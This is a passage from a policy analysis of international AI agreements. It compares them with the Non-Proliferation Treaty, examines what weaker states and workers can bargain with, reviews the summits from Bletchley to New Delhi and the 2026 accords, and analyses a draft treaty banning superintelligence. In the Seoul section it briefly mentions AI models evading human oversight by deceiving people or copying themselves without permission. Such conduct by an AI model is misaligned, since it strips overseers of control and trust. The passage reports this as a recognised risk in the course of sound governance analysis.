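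It would be safer to have the minimum share take effect automatically and let the parties negotiate for more. Ord was unsure whether modest measures, such as official posts that represent future generations but have no binding power, lead to stronger ones or reduce the pressure for them. A guaranteed share is different because it changes what the weaker side gets if later talks fail. If that side has a one-in-ten chance of winning, it could bargain for about 1,150 units with no minimum and about 1,950 with a guaranteed 10 per cent.

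## What weaker parties lose or keep by agreeing to safety first

Most countries and most workers have no realistic chance of winning an AI race. Unlike the weaker of two great powers, they have no such chance to trade away, so their bargaining leverage depends on what stronger parties need from them. Many governments were in a similar position in 1968, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature.

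### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members promised never to acquire any and accepted inspections. In return, members with nuclear technology would help the rest use it peacefully, and Article VI committed every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Inspectors could check whether a member such as Mexico was building a bomb, but Article VI set no deadline and provided no inspectors or way to measure progress.

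Non-nuclear states did keep one source of leverage. The treaty took effect in 1970 for only 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. At the members' 1995 meeting in New York, the nuclear powers wanted an indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other countries proposed renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time, which would have given them another chance to bargain in 2020.

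Canada collected more than a hundred sponsors for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. But supporters of the extension feared that a divided vote would weaken the treaty, so dissenters could still win concessions in return for letting the extension pass without a vote. South Africa, which had dismantled its small nuclear arsenal, proposed linking the extension to a set of principles on disarmament. Arab governments objected that Israel had never joined the treaty, and they obtained a resolution on the Middle East.

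| Promise in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 | A treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is not in force |
| Early agreement to stop producing nuclear material for weapons | No treaty, and delegates have hardly begun to negotiate |
| Steady cuts, with elimination as the final goal | Deep American and Russian cuts, but China's arsenal is growing |
| Efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No agreement, and Israel remains outside the NPT |
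| Stronger reviews every five years | Agreed final documents in 2000 and 2010, but no agreement on substance at the other reviews |

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. But the United States and Russia made most of these cuts under their own agreements as the Cold War ended, and they might have done so without the NPT.

After 1995, non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty expire. Any of them can still withdraw with three months' notice, but a country that does so invites sanctions and may frighten its neighbours into seeking nuclear weapons too. It is unclear whether they could have got more by insisting on renewal every 25 years. Letting the treaty lapse in 2020 would have hurt them as well, so the nuclear powers might not have believed a threat to do so.

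The promise to share peaceful nuclear technology was kept better. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps members with cancer treatment, crop breeding and power generation, although only about thirty countries have nuclear power stations. But in 2008 the main suppliers agreed to nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb partly to obtain such trade had some reason to feel cheated.

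By the 2010s, many non-nuclear governments had lost patience with Article VI. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession. They hoped to stigmatise nuclear weapons without waiting for the nuclear powers to agree, much as campaigners had done with landmines. No nuclear-armed state has joined, so the ban binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons.

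In May 2026, an NPT review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final dispute was over a sentence stating that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. By then, successive drafts of the disarmament section had dropped criticism of countries that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, the principle that extending the NPT indefinitely does not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely, and a call to replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons.

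The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the shortened text. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that the text would at least have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. But even a successful conference would have given non-nuclear states little new. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have caused the talks to fail if Iran had not.

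Defenders of the NPT reply that non-nuclear states gained security whether or not the nuclear powers disarmed, because their neighbours gave up the bomb too. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. American alliances and the expense of the weapons also kept the number down. Still, inspections gave neighbours a reason to trust one another's restraint. Ukraine is a hard case for this reply because Russia invaded it after it had joined the NPT in 1994 and given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in return for assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia.

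The same reply would be stronger for an AI pact that prevented human extinction, since every country would gain. But smaller states might also give up more. Sweden and Japan became rich without nuclear weapons, whereas a country without advanced AI might fall behind in almost every industry. Smaller states could therefore be right to sign and still regret getting so little in return. They would keep some leverage if the pact's council needed their consent to renew its wider powers, as they did with the NPT's 25-year term.

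### What states without frontier AI can withhold

A state's most obvious leverage is that it could stay out of a survival pact and host developers who want to escape the training limit. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that more efficient computing keeps reducing the cost of building a model with any given level of ability. More countries will therefore be able to build systems that only the leaders can build today, and their consent will become more valuable. But this leverage could disappear quickly if one power became strong enough to shut down foreign data centres without anybody's consent.

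Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines probably have the most leverage now. Several stages of the supply chain each depend on a single company, and the Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Dennis and colleagues note that Washington needed the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to restrict China's access. Their leverage should grow for some years as demand for chips rises, then shrink if the United States and China build their own supply. But these countries depend on American military protection or trade, so they cannot use this leverage very freely against Washington.

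Minerals and energy should also become more valuable while companies rush to build data centres. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and Gulf states can offer cheap power and quick permits. But buyers look for alternatives when a supplier makes demands. After China held back rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan financed production in Australia and reduced its dependence on Chinese supplies. AI could speed up the search for substitutes. Energy gives a country leverage mainly when it can supply power sooner than the United States or China can at home, and that advantage should shrink once those two countries have built enough power stations.

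Leverage from data will probably shrink soonest. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data generated by other AI systems, and Dennis and colleagues warn that this favours companies that already have the best systems. Hospital records and recordings of less common languages may remain valuable for longer. But a country can bargain with a dataset only once, because it cannot get the copies back after selling it.

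Large markets are a more lasting source of leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, suggest India could demand better terms because it is the largest open market for the technology giants and was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India's leverage should grow with its people's incomes, as long as AI companies need customers to pay for their investments. It would shrink if AI made those companies' owners so productive that they no longer needed foreign sales. Closing a market also does more harm to a country as its hospitals and businesses come to rely on foreign AI.

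Finally, states can withhold legitimacy, meaning their acceptance that the rules are rightful. The dissenters of 1995 won concessions this way, even though they would have lost a vote. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the organisation. Only the rich democracies of the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. The leading powers have a reason to listen to those 118 countries if they want them to enforce the rules willingly. That reason weakens as the leading powers become more able to enforce the rules themselves.

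A survival pact would use up some of these sources of leverage but not others. A country that signs can no longer trade its participation for a share of the gains, and it has already lent the pact some legitimacy. It can still bargain over its minerals, equipment or market, unless the pact obliges it to supply them. But a small country acting alone is usually easy to replace, so smaller states would have to bargain together to have the kind of leverage China and India had in the ozone talks.

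### Paying for safety with benefits

Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit-sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from AI. They identify three broad motives. Some supporters want growth in poorer countries and help for workers who lose their jobs. Others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate technology themselves. Leading powers may also share benefits to win allies, customers or signatures on a safety agreement.

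About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. At the prices Dennis and colleagues used, moderate use of an advanced model cost about $18 a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling quickly, so markets may spread some benefits without any agreement. But markets will not necessarily give poorer countries control over the technology or a share of its profits.

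Dennis and colleagues sort the options into three groups. An option's value to a weaker party depends partly on what that party would keep if the provider later changed its mind.

| Type of benefit | Examples | What the recipient would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, data, training for engineers | Skills, data and chips on its own soil, but not rented computing power |
| Access to finished systems | Cheap online use, downloadable models | Downloaded models, but not online access |
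| Financial proceeds | Cash, a global fund, shares in AI companies | Money already received and any shares it owns |

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on American policy, proposes that the United States offer other countries benefits in return for safety agreements. It could give allies monitored access to its best private models if they prevented the spread of dangerous systems within their borders. It could also offer rivals defensive technology if they stopped the riskiest development. With less to fear from its competitors, the United States could then slow down and do more safety work.

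The plan would share technology with weaker states in return for their signatures, but sharing can also make the world less safe. Dennis and colleagues cite research suggesting that help that narrows the gap between leader and follower may encourage the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. The essay therefore recommends safeguards, such as sharing models that are one to three generations old, monitoring their use and keeping the ability to cut off access.

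These safeguards also let the provider put pressure on the recipient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's own AI industry would be worth 2 a year to it, and that access to American systems is worth 5. The country accepts access and closes its industry, gaining 3 a year. At first, Washington cannot demand favours worth more than 3 a year, because the country would go back to its own industry. Ten years later, the engineers have emigrated and the industry cannot be revived, so Washington can demand favours worth up to 5 a year. If it demands 4.5, the country is left with 0.5 a year, a quarter of what it would have had without the deal.

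Dennis and colleagues warn about this kind of dependence, and Wiaterek and Snoeij think current proposals will probably reinforce the power of the United States and China. They point to benefit-sharing in global health, where poorer countries supply genetic material for research but usually do not get the resulting products, including those for pandemics. The United Nations has also called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, yet poorer countries have gained little from it. These examples show that promises to share often disappoint, although poorer countries might have received even less without them.

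*Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. Votes on when to release a new system would count as power-sharing. The essay argues that China might refuse to stop its most advanced work in return for benefits alone, because the United States could later take them away. Smaller states have the same reason to distrust benefits, but less leverage to demand a share of power.

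Weaker parties could ask for benefits that are hard to take back. Engineers a country trains and employs at home will still be there if a foreign company cuts off its service. A fund that holds shares in AI companies can keep paying dividends after a change of government in Washington, if American courts protect its ownership. Aid budgets are less dependable. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income.

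Promises from companies are fragile too. The Windfall Clause, a proposal that Dennis and colleagues discuss, would have AI developers commit to sharing exceptionally large profits before they know whether they will earn any. OpenAI made a similar commitment when it capped investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025.

Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with internet infrastructure and with specialised AI tools for health care or farming. Both carry little risk of misuse, and the cables and phone masts would stay in place if relations worsened. But neither would give a poor country much influence over how the leading powers develop AI, so Dennis and colleagues also want such countries to take part in decisions about safety.

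### Workers and gradual disempowerment

Workers have leverage because employers need them. If a strike stops a factory that earns 100 a day, the owners lose 100 for every day they refuse to settle. If AI systems can keep four fifths of production going, the owners lose only 20 a day and can hold out much longer. But a strike may still stop the whole factory if the remaining fifth of the work is essential and only people can do it.

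In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from factories to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because these systems cannot function without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also have formal controls, such as voting, but a government is more likely to respect a vote if it needs the voters' cooperation afterwards.

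As AI takes over more of this work, people lose their usefulness and some of their ability to object. A union has less leverage from striking, and a government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their people. Losses in one area can lead to losses in another. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying, and governments that depend on those companies are less likely to restrain them.

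Humans could lose influence as each company and government adopts AI because its competitors do, even if nobody plans this and no AI system rebels. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss could be irreversible, and call it an existential risk. A pact that kept AI systems under human control could leave the danger in place, because people might control each system and still lose influence over the institutions that use them.

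Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but neglect how people's resistance could slow them. People who expect to lose their jobs may strike, form political parties or sabotage the technology long before they become powerless. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union may absorb the shock better than the United States because it has stronger traditions of worker protection and social security.

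English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, but Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Hollywood writers gained more in 2023, when the studios accepted limits on using AI in scriptwriting after a strike of almost five months. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier generations.

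These examples show that disempowerment is not inevitable, but they do not refute Kulveit and colleagues' main point. The studios conceded because they still needed writers. The British government needed soldiers to suppress the Luddites, and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when AI can replace both writers and soldiers. The main question is whether people will organise and win lasting protection before then. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect people to fight for that protection, but much weaker reasons to expect them to win it.

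Another objection is that people could prosper without working, by owning shares in AI companies or living on payments from a government that taxed those companies. Pensioners already live well without anybody needing their labour, but they can vote, and they have working relatives who expect pensions of their own one day. Courts and governments would also have to keep enforcing property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would remain dependable once they no longer relied on the public. Norway gives some reason for hope. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one while saving much of the revenue for its citizens, though it still needs them to work and pay taxes.

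For now, workers may have more leverage than they realise. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, argues that companies struggle to reorganise work around AI unless they draw on the knowledge of the people who do that work. It notes that Ford recently rehired veteran engineers after failures in its AI systems. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* calls for rebuilding workers' power because the gains from automation are likely to be unevenly shared. Both are sympathetic to unions, but their advice makes sense even for someone unsure how far automation will go, because bargaining early would help workers if AI soon replaces most of them and do them little harm if it doesn't.

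Whether workers lose by putting a safety agreement first depends on what it restricts. A strict limit on training could delay the systems most able to replace them, preserving their leverage and giving them more time to organise. A looser limit, aimed only at the most dangerous future models, would let companies keep automating offices and factories with existing systems. If workers waited for such a pact to make AI safe before asking for a share of the gains, they could find that strikes no longer hurt their employers much. They would do better to seek company shares, board seats or a legal right to part of the proceeds while employers still need them, because they could keep these after their labour had lost its value. They would still need courts and governments willing to protect those rights.

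## What AI agreements since 2023 have done with broader aims

Since November 2023, governments have signed a series of joint statements about AI, and leading companies have made their own promises. The governments' statements covered development and fairness as well as survival from the start, so they resemble the Helsinki Final Act more than the narrow pact in the floor and ceiling claims. They still show what happened to each aim as governments kept meeting.

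### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The series began at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories also wanted AI to improve health, education and food security, and to help developing countries build up their own abilities. But their joint agenda covered only safety, with no comparable work on development. Governments would build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and each would develop safety policies suited to its own circumstances.

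Six months later, in Seoul, governments went further on both subjects. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, an annex on safety research, and a longer statement by ministers from 27 countries and the Union. The ministers described two severe risks. A model might help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe unless developers took precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

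The ministers also agreed that the benefits of AI "should be shared equitably". They gave six numbered paragraphs to safety, four to innovation and three to inclusivity, but they set dates only for work on safety.

China signed neither Seoul text. In the leaders' declaration, governments promised to promote democratic values and backed a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. Those commitments may have put Beijing off, but the ministers' statement contained neither. Brazil and Ireland had also dropped out since Bletchley, while Mexico and New Zealand had joined.

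France and India led the Paris summit of February 2025, which the organisers called an "action" summit rather than a safety summit. According to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, the signatories wanted AI to have a positive effect on jobs, and wanted to avoid "market concentration" so that more people could use it. Krishnamurthy (2025) reports in *AI Action Summit* that more than fifty countries signed the summit's statement, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom, and that the participants sidelined discussion of AI's risks. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on.

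In February 2026, India hosted a summit with an even stronger emphasis on access. The preamble to its declaration links the promise of AI to all of humanity sharing its benefits (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). The declaration's seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills development (Bhavsar, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). One pillar concerns secure and trusted systems, but none is devoted to catastrophe. This time, the United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the text, as did China.

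Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants had hoped to keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a few American and Chinese companies. They got large promises of investment but few binding commitments. The declaration's principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026).

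Separately, in August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a yearly dialogue between governments. The panel reports on AI's opportunities and risks but does not recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military uses. The dialogue covers both safety and help for countries that lack computing power and trained staff. The Assembly scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva.

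None of these arrangements has an enforcement mechanism, so the last column of the table shows only how governments were to revisit the subject.

| Text | Who joined | On catastrophe | On fairness and development | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Harm could be "catastrophic"; the focus of joint work | Development goals, but no joint programme | Another summit in 2024 |
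| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (ministers), without China | Weapons and loss of human oversight described as severe risks | Benefits "should be shared equitably" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | More than 50 countries, without the US and UK | No risk thresholds | Access, jobs, market concentration, environment | Other international meetings |
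| United Nations, August 2025 | General Assembly, by consensus | Panel assesses risks, except military ones | Dialogue covers help for poorer countries | Yearly reports and meetings |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first, including the US, UK and China | One pillar on secure and trusted AI | Access to AI resources, skills, growth | Another summit, in Switzerland |

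Between 2023 and 2026, the summits' emphasis moved from danger to access and growth. This shift away from safety is not what we would expect if agreement on survival crowded out fairness. But fairness gained little beyond more attention in the summit texts. No summit created a fund that poorer countries could draw on or gave them a right to use the strongest models.

The choice of host explains much of the change. Britain wanted to lead on safety, France wanted investment and India wanted access for developing countries, and each could shape the agenda in the year it held the summit. This makes it hard to credit or blame the Bletchley Declaration for what came later. India did benefit from inheriting an established series of summits, which slightly supports the floor claim. However, developing countries were also pressing for access at the United Nations, and probably would have done so without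 Bletchley.

The summits also had no regular reviews of earlier promises like those that followed the Helsinki Final Act. Each host started a new text, and nobody had to account for the old one. Delegates reviewing the Seoul commitments in Paris would have had to ask what had happened to the promised thresholds. In New Delhi, they could have asked which governments had done anything to share benefits equitably.

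Some of the safety work continued because it had its own staff and timetable. Governments at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report on the dangers of advanced AI, and full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Several countries kept the safety institutes they had founded around the time of the first summits, although Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit.

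### Why Washington and London refused in Paris

The simplest explanation for the Paris refusals is that the agenda had become too broad. The hosts added jobs, market concentration and the environment to it, and two governments that had signed at Bletchley and Seoul refused to sign. If that explanation is right, drafters of a survival pact should keep fairness out of it.

Britain's explanation does not fit this very well. A government spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. These objections were mainly about what the text left out. A narrow statement on security might have satisfied the government, but so might the same broad statement with a stronger passage on security.

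The US government did not explain in detail why it refused to sign. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) reports the American view that excessive regulation could stifle the technology. Vice President JD Vance made that argument in his speech to the summit and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Given that attitude, the US government is very unlikely to have preferred a statement only about catastrophe.

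The change of president seems to explain the US refusal to sign the Paris statement better than the change of agenda does. Joe Biden's government had signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, which both already covered development, and the Seoul text also covered the equitable sharing of benefits. Donald Trump had been back in office for three weeks when the Paris summit ended.

Some of the new material probably did make signing harder. Trump's administration was cutting climate and diversity programmes at home, so a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI was unlikely to appeal to it. The passage on market concentration also applied most obviously to American companies. This shows that a government may reject particular aims it dislikes, but not that every added aim drives members away. Some aims attract members, as financial help did in the ozone treaties.

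The United States' actions a year later also count against the idea that breadth was the main obstacle. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the members of the United Nations panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and American diplomats called the panel an overreach. About a week later, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was at least as broad as the Paris one. The head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States evidently objected less to language about sharing than to international bodies that might gain influence over American companies.

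The Paris statement was not binding either, so fear of obligations cannot be the whole explanation. American relations with the host may have mattered too. But broad texts have won general support when they required little. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus, one led by the United States on safe AI for sustainable development and one led by China on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

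The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, where the commitments on danger were general, and in New Delhi, where the commitments on access were voluntary. China did not join the statement in which ministers began to define severe risks, nor did the United States join the one that called for more coordinated governance. This fits the trade-off between depth and participation, though four summits are too few to establish it. A survival pact would face the same trade-off even if it left out fairness, because a strict training limit would require far more than these texts do.

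### The agreements of September 2026

In 2024, the United States and China came close to a survival-only agreement on AI when they agreed to restrict its control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want to build on that precedent. The two countries' dialogue and incident channel came only in September 2026. The next exchange was due by November, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

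The American government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese name could more easily cover subjects such as trade in chips or access for developing countries. But neither government has committed to negotiating about shares, and other countries are not taking part. The dialogue might widen if officials find that they cannot discuss incidents without discussing who holds the chips. It might also give both governments a reason to tell the United Nations that they are already dealing with the matter. Two weeks after the announcement, it is too early to see either outcome.

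On 29 September, the heads of the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined Trump in signing a separate, voluntary White House accord on how companies supervise themselves. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It gives workers and other countries no share of the proceeds, and no court can enforce it.

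On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He had already rejected guardrails two weeks earlier, so the accord cannot have caused his opposition, even if he seems to be using it as grounds for doing no more. The companies' behaviour will be better evidence. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. If it stops asking for them now that it can point to a voluntary accord, that would support the ceiling claim. If the auditors publish failures and legislators respond with binding rules, that would support the floor claim. So far, Trump has named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which suggests that the government expects to do more, but not that it will be stricter or fairer.

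The accord followed a public call for restraint by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic committed to the first step and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. None of the three steps determines who benefits from AI.

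Amodei's proposal and the accord came seventeen days apart. The accord included outside auditors but no common limit on the pace of development, so the signatories adopted something close to the easiest of Amodei's three steps. The law of the least ambitious program would predict this outcome for a group that included Meta, though nobody outside the talks knows whether a stricter version was ever offered.

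Three years of mostly non-binding texts are not enough to show whether agreement on survival leads to deeper cooperation or caps it. None of the summit declarations was a survival-only agreement, and the accord and the dialogue are too new to have had much effect. Most of these texts also required too little to build much trust or to give campaigners much reason to relax. A better test would be an agreement that required a concession from both powers, such as advance notice of their largest training runs, followed by several years of observing what else the two governments were willing to discuss.

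### What a binding pact might contain

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how a much stricter agreement might treat broader aims. Its first article bans superintelligence and also requires members to stop activities that materially advance towards it, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. The other articles mostly cover how to check and enforce compliance.

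Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their draft AI agreement on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but their version of the treaty's promise about peaceful benefits is weaker. Members seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI while avoiding its dangers. The draft contains no fund, no payments to displaced workers and no right to a share of profits.

Members would still get some benefits. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the pact's technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but sellers would normally have to refuse outsiders, which would make access to chips a reward for joining.

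Chipmaking machines would be harder to get than chips, because every government on the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve their sale. A country such as India could join, buy chips and run AI services in its hospitals, but either power could stop it from importing the machines to make its own chips. Scher and colleagues include this rule for safety, because a member could otherwise build up a chip industry and then withdraw. But the rule would leave most members dependent on suppliers they could not replace.

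The council would also control changes to the agreement. Ordinary members could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. An amendment would take effect for everyone once all the council's members agreed, so a country outside the council could be bound by a change it had opposed. Every three years, the council would invite all members to a review conference. Members could complain there that poorer countries had received too little, as non-nuclear states have done at reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they could not vote to change the terms.

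Safety limits could change more quickly. The head of the technical body could tighten the training limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either founding power could veto approval. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. If that continued for five years, training that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the draft requires monitoring. The draft would restrict research on better algorithms partly to prevent this, but if the restrictions failed, either power could leave the limit nearly useless by vetoing a tighter one.

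The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Countries that left, like those that never joined, could still face sabotage or military strikes if there was credible evidence that they were trying to build superintelligence. These rules make it harder for anyone to escape the training limit, but they remove much of the leverage that smaller states might get from threatening to stay out or leave.

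Scher and colleagues address fairness to some extent. They suggest that leaders might require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions, and they expect humanity to work on such problems during the halt. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they also cite a public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" as well as scientific agreement that it is safe. The public might reasonably withhold its consent until it knew who would own the results, which would link safety to the division of gains without requiring rivals to agree on shares today.

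But the draft articles contain no such condition, and under the proposed rules the council would decide whether to add one. A smaller state that wanted the condition would have to insist on it before joining, because afterwards it could not amend the agreement or leave with its chips.
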